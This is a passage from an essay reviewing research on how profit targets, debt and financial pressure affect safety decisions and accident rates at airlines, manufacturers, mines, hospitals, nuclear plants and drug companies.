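Here R is the firm's resources, A is the target, S is the survival point, and k is a number for how strongly the manager reacts. Suppose an airline wants reserves of $500 million and would fail if they fell to $100 million. A bad year takes them from $400 million to $200 million. The gap below the target grows from $100 million to $300 million, so a manager who is watching the target takes three times as much risk as before. But the margin above failure shrinks from $300 million to $100 million, so a manager who is watching survival takes only a third as much. (When resources exceed the target, the first formula also gives more risk as the surplus grows, because the manager can afford to lose some of it.)

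Experiments give the model some support. *Aspirations or survival* (Guy Moshe Ross, 2021) reports four randomised studies. In one, people focused on an aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below that level than when they were above it. Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2017) expected new firms' risk preferences to change with age and size, because they thought both would affect how much founders attend to survival. They followed 14,760 new professional services firms in *Variable Risk Preferences in New Firm Growth and Survival* and found that risk preferences did change as the firms aged and grew. However, business records show only what founders did, so their attention has to be inferred.

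How a firm responds to a shortfall depends a great deal on when its managers shift their attention from meeting the target to surviving. In *Less Likely to Fail*, an earlier study of shipbuilders, Greve frames this as a question of whether managers see the shortfall as a gap they can repair or as a threat to the firm's existence. Managers with large resources are less likely to see it as a threat. Those at a big shipyard that misses its profit target may take the risk of expanding the factory, while those at a small one with the same shortfall may worry about whether it will last the year.

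### Why a crash frightens a poor airline more

Replacing an aircraft model whose safety is in doubt is like buying fire insurance, because the cost is certain and the disaster may never come. Managers focused on this year's profit target will dislike the expense, particularly if they are already below the target, while those focused on the firm's survival may find it attractive.

Suppose two airlines fly the same aircraft model, whose safety is in doubt, and replacing it would cost each of them $30 million. Each airline that keeps it has a 0.5% chance per year of a crash that would cost the airline $400 million, mostly in lost bookings. The expected loss is $2 million a year (0.5% × $400 million), so the replacement would take 15 years to pay for itself, and both finance directors could reasonably oppose it. But one airline has reserves of $2 billion and the other has $250 million, so a crash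 would put only the poorer one out of business. For that airline, spending the $30 million would remove that risk, which is 1 in 200 each year.

Gaba and Greve's prediction concerns managers, while the judgment-proof problem, which seems to contradict it, concerns shareholders. In the judgment-proof problem, a firm close to bankruptcy has less reason to be careful because other people will bear much of the damage. The shareholders of a struggling airline can lose only what their shares are still worth, which may not be much, but its senior managers could lose their jobs and reputations. The prediction is therefore more plausible where managers control the decision than where owners press them to gamble.

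An airline that is too poor also won't buy new aircraft, however much its managers fear a crash. If the replacement cost $200 million, it would use up most of the weaker airline's reserves and could cause the bankruptcy its managers were trying to avoid.

### What the airlines did

To test the prediction, Gaba and Greve used airfleets.net, a website that lists passenger aircraft across the industry, to find which aircraft each airline owned and when it sold them. They combined this with accident records for airlines worldwide. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they counted only hull losses, which are accidents that leave an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. This leaves out nearly everything that goes wrong on a flight, but airlines would find it hard to hide or play down the loss of an aircraft.

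Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after a hull loss, and those with high profits by 29%. If both groups would otherwise have sold the same number of aircraft, the low-profit airlines would have sold about 20% more than the high-profit ones. Among airlines with similar, worse-than-average records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell aircraft than those with higher profits.

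| | Higher profit | Low profit |
|---|---|---|
| Better safety record | Least reason to fear failure. Sales rose 29% after a hull loss. | Money is short, so a crash would be harder to survive. Sales rose 55%. |
| Worse safety record | There is a safety problem, but the airline has money to withstand a scandal. | Both results are poor and fear of failure should be greatest. These airlines were 50% more likely to sell than profitable ones with similar records. |

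Gaba and Greve predicted this pattern, and profit made the most difference where the safety record was also poor. Profitable airlines still responded to accidents. Those with good safety records sold 29% more aircraft after an accident, so fear of bankruptcy cannot be the only reason airlines respond.

The researchers also examined the tone of media coverage of each aircraft model after an accident. Less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell a model when its coverage was most negative. This fits the survival account, because an airline with little money cannot wait long for frightened passengers to come back. But coverage had less influence than accident rates, which suggests that the airlines were doing more than managing their public image.

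Some of the sales may have had nothing to do with fear of a crash. An airline short of money has other reasons to sell aircraft, and an accident gives its managers an occasion to sell ones they no longer wanted. But INSEAD Knowledge describes the less profitable carriers as replacing the aircraft with models they considered more reliable, which an airline that only wanted cash would not do. A more serious weakness is that the researchers inferred managers' fear from the airline's results, and many airlines with low profits are not close to bankruptcy. The study is good evidence that low-profit airlines reacted more strongly, but weaker evidence of what their managers were thinking.

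In 2019 the researchers applied their findings to Boeing's 737 MAX, which regulators worldwide had grounded after two fatal crashes. Boeing had delivered 376 of the aircraft by February and had orders for another 4,636. Garuda Indonesia and Lion Air were reportedly dropping or reviewing their orders, but the researchers thought it unlikely that many airlines would cancel, because the biggest customers were budget carriers, which tend to be more profitable than full-service ones. Southwest had just completed its 46th profitable year in a row, and Ryanair had made €1.45 billion in 2018. Both kept the model, but this only weakly supports the theory, because Southwest flew only 737s and switching would have been very expensive whatever its profits. The pandemic then gave airlines so many other reasons to cancel orders that we can learn little about safety from later cancellations.

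### The case for rigidity

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) leads to a different expectation. It argues that people under threat take in less information, because they attend to fewer things and use fewer channels, and that control passes to fewer people, higher in the organisation. Both changes push the organisation towards the response it has learned best. The executives of a threatened airline might freeze spending and postpone fleet plans, as they did in the last downturn, even if the present threat called for something else.

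March and Shapira expect managers who fear for their firm's survival to avoid danger, whereas Staw and colleagues expect them to fall back on habit, which may or may not be safe. The two accounts often lead to the same prediction, because most firms have cautious habits. Their predictions differ when the safe course is unfamiliar and expensive. After an accident, low-profit airlines changed their fleets more than profitable airlines did. If they had fallen back on habit, they would have changed them less.

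That counts against the simplest version of threat rigidity but does not refute the theory. Airlines routinely buy and sell aircraft, so selling some may be the response their managers have learned best. Centralised control could even have helped, by giving the decision to the senior people who would worry most about a crash. The loss of information is a bigger concern for everyday safety. An executive team preoccupied with a cash crisis could make a sensible decision about a notorious aircraft model and still pay too little attention to a mechanic's report about an ordinary one.

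Staw and colleagues based their argument on existing research, including experiments on individuals under stress, and collected no new data. Findings about individuals in a laboratory may not apply to a company with 20,000 employees. More than forty years later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the work that followed in *Old Habits Die Hard* and still asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and in what circumstances. Until this is clarified, nearly any reaction to a crisis can be counted as an example of the theory if the firm has done something similar before.

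### Whether passengers were safer

Selling the aircraft model with a bad safety record is one of the most visible safety measures an airline can take. Passengers can see which model they are booked on, and newspapers report when an airline drops one, but nobody outside the airline sees whether a mechanic had time to finish an inspection. An airline that fears losing customers therefore has a reason to choose the visible measure even when spending the same money on training or maintenance would prevent more accidents. This pressure is probably weaker on cargo carriers such as FedEx and UPS, because their customers don't fly on the planes.

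INSEAD Knowledge notes that there is already good evidence that airlines' safety records decline when profits are low. Gaba and Greve do not claim that less profitable airlines are safer, and their finding is consistent with this evidence because, as Greve pointed out, people below the managers who choose the fleet make many of the savings that reduce safety. Senior managers may even replace aircraft because they suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere has made flights more dangerous.

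If so, a fleet change could be a sign of trouble. Suppose an airline's new aircraft reduce the chance of a crash by 10%, but cheaper maintenance increases it by 20%. The overall chance rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), yet the data for that year show the airline responding strongly to safety. The senior managers may have been sincere. INSEAD describes organisations as "recalcitrant tools", which leaders can only partly control because people lower down make their own decisions.

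These people also have a harder job than the executives in one respect. A chief executive can deal with the fleet in one meeting and the budget in another, but a maintenance supervisor often has to save time and inspect thoroughly in the same shift. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, from the McCombs School of Business, explains that asking someone to hit several targets at once splits their effort. The supervisor is also unlikely to think that skipping one check could put the airline out of business, so the fear of failure that makes executives more careful about safety may affect the supervisor only through an instruction to spend less.

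When an airline sells an aircraft, another airline usually buys and flies it, and the model is just as dangerous as before. The sale makes flying safer overall if the buyer maintains the aircraft better or trains its pilots more thoroughly, but if the buyer is a poorer airline with fewer mechanics, the sale may protect the seller's passengers while putting the buyer's at greater risk. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow the aircraft after each sale and compare accident rates under the old and new owners.

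### When falling behind is the greater threat

Gaba and Greve argued that safety won in airlines because managers there associate it closely with survival. By the same reasoning, poor results should make managers less careful where they believe that the firm could survive an accident but would not survive falling behind its rivals.

A start-up that makes a medical device might have enough cash for nine months and a rival about to launch a similar product. Three more months of testing would make a dangerous defect less likely, but the managers think investors will leave if the rival launches first. They also think the company could survive recalling a defective device and compensating the patients. They will be tempted to shorten the tests, and more so as the cash runs down. This can happen even if they care about patients as much as an airline executive cares about passengers, because they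 have a different belief about what would destroy the company. An AI developer that needs investors to believe it is keeping up with its rivals could face a similar choice.

Everyday injuries to workers may fit this case better than the airline case. In the Oregon study, claims for disabling injuries hardly ever threatened the survival of a large employer. If managers of large firms know this, they have little reason to see injuries as a threat to survival, and a fall in profit should move their attention towards money. In small and young firms, where high claim costs were more likely to harm the business, fear for its survival could move managers' attention towards safety. But small firms seldom have a serious injury, so their managers may not see the danger in time.

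*Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance* (Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial test by comparing privately owned British manufacturers that courts had convicted of breaking safety or environmental rules with similar firms that had no conviction. It measures how far each firm's financial performance was from an aspiration level based on the firm's own past and on its industry. Firms further below that level were more likely to have a conviction.

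Breaking these rules rarely puts a British manufacturer at risk of prosecution, let alone closure. In 2017/18 the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, received reports of 70,062 accidents and issued 11,522 enforcement notices, which order a firm to stop dangerous work or correct a problem. Only 493 firms were convicted, about one for every 23 notices. A manager in a struggling factory could easily conclude that missing the financial target was a greater danger than breaking the rules, whereas managers at a struggling airline could conclude that a crash was the greater danger. The type of decision also differs. Operations managers usually decide how a factory follows the rules, while an airline's top executives decide which aircraft it flies.

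But the survival account cannot explain why firms further above their aspiration level were also more likely to have a conviction, since they had no obvious reason to fear failure. Wiengarten and colleagues considered two explanations. Managers of very successful firms may become overconfident and think they can get away with things that others can't. Or they may expect their good results to slip and take desperate measures to keep them up. In the second case, spare capacity or stock should have helped prevent violations by giving managers other ways to maintain results. It generally did not, especially in firms that were doing well, so overconfidence looks more likely.

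The British figures include only firms that inspectors caught and courts convicted. Investigations often begin with a serious accident, and prosecutors take up only the worst cases, so some of the firms without a conviction had probably broken the same rules. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that firms become steadily more or less careful as profits rise. A firm in trouble and a firm at the height of its success may both neglect safety, for different reasons.

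Ahmadi and colleagues call the view that survival takes priority dominant in research on multiple goals. They accept it, but add that people's behaviour also depends on whether they think pursuing one goal hinders or helps the other. Managers who redesign a factory line to be both faster and safer do not have to decide which goal matters more for survival. The survival view applies when managers have looked for a solution that serves both goals and have not found one.

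The theory also has a weakness that more data on fleets cannot fix. If researchers infer which goal managers associate with survival from which one they favour, the theory will fit every case. Gaba and Greve avoided this by arguing in advance that safety was the survival goal in airlines, but that was their own judgement of the industry. Researchers could run a stronger test by asking managers in several industries what they think could put their firm out of business, then checking, after profits fall, whether firms whose managers named an accident become more careful and firms whose managers named a competitor become less careful.

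## Financial pressure and measured harm

Changing an aircraft model is only one of many decisions that affect an airline's accident rate. Researchers have also compared firms' finances with their total accidents and injuries to see whether firms that are short of money do more harm overall. Their results conflict. Accidents are so rare that chance can easily hide a real pattern or create a false one. Financial pressure also takes different forms, such as a poor year, a target just out of reach, heavy debt or a demanding new owner, and these do not all affect safety in the same way.

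### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accidents of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins, meaning profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. An accident was any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. Because accidents can reduce profit, Rose used each airline's margin from the year before. Rose also adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and the general improvement in safety over the period.

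A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. If the result were explained by permanent differences in management, with good managers running airlines that were both safe and profitable, it should have disappeared in this comparison.

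The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines. In the smallest group, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2% to 3% fewer accidents, while in the largest there was no clear effect. The estimates were too imprecise to prove that the groups differed, so Rose turned to incidents, hazardous events that fall short of an accident and are far more common. Between 1981 and 1986, an extra point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines but with more at large ones. The result for large airlines is hard to interpret because a careful airline may report incidents that a careless one would not. Rose suggested that the FAA may have supervised the largest airlines more closely, which would have left their managers less freedom to cut safety spending in a bad year.

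Other researchers have not always found the same thing. The review *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) describes a 1986 study that found no significant link between profit and safety, and a later update of Rose's work that found one only for regional airlines. It also describes a Canadian study in which small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents. Maintenance spending reduces profit in the short run, so low profit can be a sign that an airline is taking more care.

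### The danger near the target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) thought earlier studies conflicted because most had looked for safety to either rise or fall steadily as profits rose. His *Perils and Profits* (2013) covers 133 US airlines, which had 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart striking a plane. BYU reported that the risk was highest when an airline's profit was very close to its target, which Madsen based on the airline's own recent results. The risk fell by about 7% for every 10% that the profit lay above or below the target. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

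Suppose an airline aims for a profit of $100 million and could save $3 million by postponing some training. If it expects to earn $98 million, the saving would take it past the target. If it expects $101 million, an unforeseen bill could leave it short, so the saving is still tempting. But an airline expecting $60 million will miss the target either way, and one expecting $150 million doesn't need the saving. As Oster and colleagues explain the argument, an airline in serious financial trouble may even spend more on safety, because avoiding accidents is one way to improve its finances.

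A peak in accident risk near the profit target could explain why studies that assume a straight-line relationship between profit and safety disagree. Higher profit will seem to make flying safer in a sample where most airlines are above their targets, and more dangerous in one where most are below.

Oster and colleagues objected that Madsen had not shown how airlines near their targets became less safe. Labour agreements and regulations fix much of an airline's maintenance and pilot training, so managers may have little room to cut either at the end of a disappointing year. Madsen told BYU that people take risks to reach a goal without realising it, and he does not think managers set out to cut maintenance or training. His explanation is plausible but difficult to test, because a pilot or mechanic hurrying a little would not show up in the accounts.

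Madsen expects the same pattern in mining, shipping and nuclear power, though he did not study them. The British manufacturers in the previous section showed almost the reverse. Firms far above or far below their aspiration levels had more convictions. Convictions and accidents are different measures, so both findings may be right, but it would be rash to assume that firms in every industry are most dangerous near their targets.

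### Why rare accidents mislead

An airline with 300,000 flights a year and Rose's average accident rate would average about 10.3 accidents in ten years. If its margin were 7.6 points higher throughout, it would average about 9.5. But chance typically moves a ten-year total of this size up or down by about three, so nobody could detect the improvement at a single airline. Researchers have to combine data from many airlines and years, and the result depends heavily on their statistical method.

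Most of them have used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. It assumes that, after accounting for known differences between airlines, the variance of the counts (a measure of their spread) equals their average. If the true variance is larger, the method makes the estimates look more certain than they are, and a chance pattern can be mistaken for a real one.

Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024), in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents using zero-inflated and over-dispersed panel data*, found this problem in quarterly records of 94 US airlines from 1991 to 2018. The airlines averaged 0.103 accidents a quarter with a variance of about 0.146, and there were more quarters without any accident than the usual method would predict. The researchers therefore used a zero-inflated model, which treats the accident count as the result of two steps:

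Expected accidents = (1 − F) × λ

Here F is the probability that an airline is in a state where no accident can happen that quarter, and λ is the average number of accidents if it is not in that state. Profit can push the two in different directions, as in this invented example:

| | F | λ | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less profitable airline | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| More profitable airline | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

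The more profitable airline is slightly more likely to have no accidents in the quarter, but it is also more likely to have several, so its expected number of accidents is higher.

Pérez-Granja and colleagues found this combination in the real data, where higher margins went with both a higher F and a higher λ. They conclude that profitable airlines are less likely to have an accident but more likely to have further ones if they do. The second half of that conclusion rests on few cases, since only 8% of quarters with an accident had more than one. Profitable airlines' accidents also killed fewer people, though only 11 airlines had any deaths to analyse. Margins had no significant link with incidents.

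When the researchers ran an ordinary Poisson regression on the same records, a margin 10 points higher was associated with about 10% more accidents, whereas Rose's main estimate implies about 9% fewer. Rose had tested the assumption about variance and found that the earlier data did not violate it, so a mistake by Rose does not explain the reversal. The relationship may have changed, since Rose's data end in 1986 and the newer data begin in 1991.

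The newer model also predicts the most accidents for airlines with middling margins, at about 0.2 per airline each quarter, compared with 0.08 for the most profitable 25% of the sample and 0.05 for the least profitable 25%. These figures count accidents per airline, not per flight, so the peak, which resembles Madsen's, may only mean that airlines with middling margins fly more.

Because accidents are rare, another approach is to study the whole industry month by month. In *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, Stamolampros (2022) found that US airlines' total accidents and incidents rose with fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock-market volatility. Airlines cannot easily pass higher fuel costs on to passengers, so managers may look for savings elsewhere. Economic pressure could also make staff anxious and prone to error. To separate these explanations, Stamolampros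 used health and safety violations as a sign of managers' decisions and employees' online reviews as a sign of morale. The evidence favoured managers' decisions as the explanation, although both measures are rough.

Taken together, the airline studies make it likely that poor profits once led to more accidents at smaller US carriers. The evidence is much less clear for large airlines and for the industry today.

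### Meeting the forecast

Workplace injuries are common enough to avoid much of this statistical trouble. Researchers can also study how they relate to a precise, public target, the earnings per share that analysts forecast for a listed company each quarter. Investors can react severely when a company earns less than forecast. eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

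*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared firms that met or just beat the earnings forecast with firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. A firm that lands almost exactly on the forecast has often had to strain to get there. "Just beat" meant by no more than two cents a share, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The researchers matched these results to OSHA injury records from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly observations of individual workplaces at 868 firms.

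Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at the firms under the most pressure. The median was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at those firms, compared with 3.69 at the others.

Caskey and Ozel traced the extra injuries to two likely causes, one of which is heavier workloads. Employees at the firms under pressure produced more, and a 10% increase in production per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries there than at other firms. Working faster may lead people to skip precautions that take time, and longer hours leave them less rest.

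The other likely cause is reduced spending. Firms do not publish their safety budgets, so the researchers looked at discretionary spending per employee, which includes training and supervision but also much that is unrelated to safety. When firms under pressure cut this spending unusually far, injuries rose. The evidence for this cause is weaker because the researchers could not tell whether the cuts included safety spending.

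The method also puts some firms in the wrong group. A company that drove its workers hard but missed the forecast by a cent counts as not under pressure, and one that met the forecast by luck counts as under pressure. These errors probably make the measured difference smaller than the real one. The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, at firms with many government contracts and in states with higher compensation costs. Governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records, so a contractor could lose its next sale because of an injury.

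Caskey and Ozel, like Madsen, found the most harm close to a target, although Madsen's targets came from an airline's own past and theirs came from outsiders. UCLA Anderson Review also describes a 2022 study in which US firms' toxic releases were 15% higher when earnings were close to the forecast than when they were far from it. Each study has weaknesses, but together they found the same pattern for three kinds of harm, which makes it more believable that the danger comes from having a target within reach.

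Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that firms with more analysts had fewer injuries, although one might expect more if forecasts put workers at risk. In 31,336 yearly workplace observations from the same OSHA programme, a firm at the 75th percentile of analyst coverage had 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers than one at the 25th, a reduction of 16.4% from the average.

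Bradley and colleagues studied firms that lost analyst coverage because a brokerage had closed or merged. They chose these firms because analysts might prefer to follow well-run companies, which would also be safer, whereas these losses of coverage were unrelated to workplace conditions. Injury rates at the firms' workplaces rose 33.2% relative to similar workplaces elsewhere. That is a surprisingly large effect when a firm usually loses only one of its analysts, so the finding that injuries increased is more credible than the estimate of how much.

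Forecasts and analysts can affect safety differently. Analysts set the forecasts that firms try to beat, but some also ask about injuries and accidents, which can cost shareholders money. Bradley and colleagues found that firms with more analysts discussed safety more often on calls with investors and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. The safety benefit of analyst coverage remained after they accounted for firms' attempts to meet forecasts. A company that many analysts follow and that is comfortably ahead of its forecast is under scrutiny but has little reason to rush.

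### Debt, windfalls and booms

Even a firm with no target to meet may be unable to pay for a precaution. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examined this problem at 2,251 listed US firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by about 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. These figures compare the same workplace at different times. Earlier debt predicted injuries but later debt did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

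Debt is still something managers choose, and they may choose it when they are expanding or in difficulty. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash some firms had for reasons unrelated to safety:

| Event | Firms affected | Cash | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 law cut the tax on bringing foreign profits home from 35% to 5.25% | Firms with foreign profits | Rose | Fell |
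| Credit markets seized up in 2007–8 | Firms with a lot of debt to repay in the following year | Fell | Rose |
| Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell back | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil companies | Followed the oil price | Moved the opposite way |

The researchers scaled up the effects of smaller changes to estimate that a large increase in cash flow, equal to about 15% of a firm's assets, would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The tax cut itself seems to have reduced injuries by only about 2.4%. The individual tests also have flaws. In the credit crisis, the affected workplaces had already been on a different path from the others, and the oil test covered only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies. But it would be difficult for a single alternative explanation to fit three unrelated events.

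These firms may have harmed themselves as well as their workers. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a firm's market value fell after its injury rate rose, and they very roughly estimated the loss at $99,000 per injury. If that is right, some of the precautions the firms gave up would have paid for themselves. But a firm that must repay a loan in March cannot wait three years for the benefit of a safer machine. Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links injuries to the cost-cutting that creditors demand after a firm breaks the conditions of a loan.

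Safety can also get worse when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, by Charles, Johnson and colleagues, studied US metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, the mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules, although they presumably had more money to spend on safety.

The likely reason is that stopping production costs more when prices are high. If a repair closes a mine for ten hours, it costs $200,000 in lost earnings when the mine earns $20,000 an hour, but $500,000 when a higher metal price raises earnings to $50,000 an hour. Managers then have more reason to put off the repair, even though the mine can more easily afford it.

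In Cohn and Wardlaw's test, by contrast, the non-oil factories' parent companies had more cash, but an hour of production at the factories was worth no more than before. Extra money is therefore most likely to improve safety when it does not also make production more urgent.

### When new owners want more profit

Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, matched buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007 with injury records and compared the companies' workplaces with others of similar size in the same industries. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% between the four years before a buyout and the four years after it, although critics expect private equity firms to cut costs in ways that harm workers. The improvement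 began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth.

OSHA inspectors also found fewer violations after buyouts, which is evidence against under-reporting as the explanation for the fall in recorded injuries. The new owners cut staff mostly at the safer workplaces, so the fall was not simply a result of eliminating dangerous jobs. Executives told the researchers that they had collected more information and monitored operations more closely. They said they had also streamlined work so that employees handled goods less often, which makes a job both quicker and safer. Pagell and colleagues found something similar in factories that managed safety and production together.

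The owners could expect to gain from this. Companies whose injury rates fell further after a buyout were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for private equity to sell. But debt still seemed to matter, since injuries fell less after buyouts that relied more on borrowing.

An earlier draft of *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018) reported that injuries fell after buyouts of listed companies but not after buyouts of companies that were already private. One explanation is that leaving the stock market frees managers from quarterly forecasts. Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed, which Cohn and colleagues read as a possible sign of earlier short-term pressure. Bradley and colleagues interpret analyst coverage in the opposite way, as a protection for workers. Analysts may well both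 protect workers and add short-term pressure, and neither study can show which effect is stronger at a given firm.

Private equity acquisitions seem to have harmed hospital patients. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared older Americans' insurance records from 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with records from 259 others. Hospital-acquired complications, such as falls and infections, rose by about 25% at the 51 hospitals relative to the others. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the acquired hospitals had also begun to treat younger patients and to transfer more patients elsewhere.

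The two results concern different groups, workers and patients. An employer bears much of the cost of injuries to workers, and a poor safety record may put off a future buyer of the company. A hospital that employs fewer nurses saves money immediately, while patients seldom know its infection rate and often cannot choose another hospital. The new owners may have wanted profit equally in both cases but had more to gain from protecting workers than patients.

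A stronger profit motive can even improve safety, as it did in US nuclear power. Utilities used to run reactors under regulated prices, which largely let them recover their costs from customers. Around 2000, they sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned money only by selling electricity at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the ones that utilities kept. She found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the buyers would neglect it. The sold reactors also generated more electricity.

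A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts, so the new owners had a strong reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns, and those faults also threaten safety. A strict federal regulator oversaw the reactors throughout, which limited what any owner could cut. But Hausman could measure only fairly frequent events. An owner that prevents costly shutdowns may still do too little to prevent a meltdown, because one may never happen while the company owns the plant.

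Profit-seeking owners therefore seem most likely to improve safety when events that hurt people also quickly cost the owner money, and when the firm has enough cash to act. They are more likely to do harm when savings are immediate and the victims cannot make the owner pay. None of these conditions depends much on how greedy the owner is.

### Two effects of a bad year

Rose found that low-profit airlines have more accidents, and Gaba and Greve found that they respond more strongly to them. Both can be true because senior executives choose the fleet, while people lower down make most of the everyday decisions. Rose noted that most airline accidents have causes such as crew error, poor maintenance and inadequate training, which depend heavily on those everyday decisions. Caskey and Ozel's evidence on workloads and spending also points to decisions made lower down in the firm.

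Everyday savings and fleet changes probably also affect safety at different speeds. Rose linked accidents to the previous year's margin, so a bad year seems to reduce safety quickly. Replacing part of a fleet takes longer, and the benefit lasts for as long as the airline flies the new aircraft. A bad year could therefore make an airline more dangerous at first and safer several years later. A study would miss part of this effect if it counted accidents only in the following year or looked only at fleet changes.

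## How attention to safety rises after accidents and fades

Managers' concern for safety also changes for reasons other than profit. It rises almost immediately after an accident, then tends to fade as years pass without another. Cyert and March's theory gives a reason to expect this. They thought that the members of a firm never fully reconcile their goals, and that the firm can function anyway because managers attend to different goals at different times, which they called sequential attention. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, also describes firms living with the conflict by leaving decisions to separate departments and by keeping slack.

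Suppose an airline's head of maintenance wants an extra day each month to inspect every aircraft, and its head of scheduling wants the aircraft flying. In March a mechanic finds a crack, and the executives grant the extra day. By October passengers are complaining about cancelled flights, and the executives take the day back without anyone asking whether the aircraft still need the extra inspections. Nobody has worked out how many cancellations are worth accepting to find a crack. Neither manager has much reason to force a final decision, because each got their way when their own problem was the urgent one.

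Managers who rank their goals by importance would favour the same goal in every conflict, regardless of which one had recently caused trouble. *Content and process* cites research on firms that were doing badly on both profit and an outside rating of their governance. These firms were the least likely to adopt the practices the rating rewarded, which suggests they put profit first. Managers can also balance two goals within the same decision, as they did in the factories that ran safety and production through one joint system.

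A single decision rarely shows which method a firm uses. An airline that grounds aircraft after a crash may always put safety first, or it may be focusing on safety only because that is its most pressing problem at the moment. The difference should appear after several years without an accident, when an airline that ranks safety first will still be paying for the precautions.

Attending to goals one at a time works badly when progress on one undoes progress on another. In a study of carmakers described in *Content and process*, a change that improved safety, efficiency or reliability could help or harm the other two. Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, noted that earlier studies of attention to goals had covered at most two goals, so we know little about how managers switch among the many goals of a real firm.

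### Drug companies after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that a serious error pushes a firm towards safety and away from efficiency and innovation. They developed the theory from the history of NASA, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. They then tested it on companies that introduced drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

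UT News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reported that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error in those years. The researchers counted an error when a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve a new one, or a drug's label gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. They measured a company's focus on innovation by its patent applications, and its focus on safety by drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials.

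After a serious error, drug companies applied for significantly fewer patents and did more testing. The effect on safety then weakened, and they returned to other activities that led to new errors. The data cover only eight years, so their attention must have shifted back within a few years, whereas the two shuttle accidents were 17 years apart.

Francisco Polidoro told UT News that "there was no single data point in our entire sample to support" other researchers' suggestion that a firm could be equally good at two competing goals. In CU Denver Business School's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016), David Chandler attributes this to every organisation's limited resources. A scientist checking whether an existing drug damages the heart has less time to look for new drugs, and an executive dealing with side effects has less time for the research plan.

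This seems to contradict what Pagell and colleagues found in factories, but the type of work may explain the difference. One change to a packing line can serve both goals, whereas patenting a new molecule doesn't help patients who take an older drug. Giving both goals high priority is probably hardest when the same few people must do separate work for each.

Changes in patents and trials are also an imperfect measure of attention. If the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the company may have to run more trials to sell it, however its managers feel about safety. A company may also apply for fewer patents because it has lost money and can afford less research. Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee estimated in *Unpacking the effects of adverse regulatory events* that safety changes to a drug's label cost its maker between $569 million and $882 million on average. An earlier version of their paper found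 that drugs the FDA had reviewed quickly were more likely to need serious label changes, so haste may have caused some of the errors.

### How long the caution lasts

In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro names complacency as the most common reason that firms forget serious errors. After a long period without one, people start to see what once worried them as normal or improbable, and cost-cutting resumes. Firms also forget as staff leave, new executives arrive and departments reorganise. Journalists and regulators press firms to remember, but mostly after a disaster. Warnings may also become scarcer as attention fades. According to *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014), people at NASA were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was poor.

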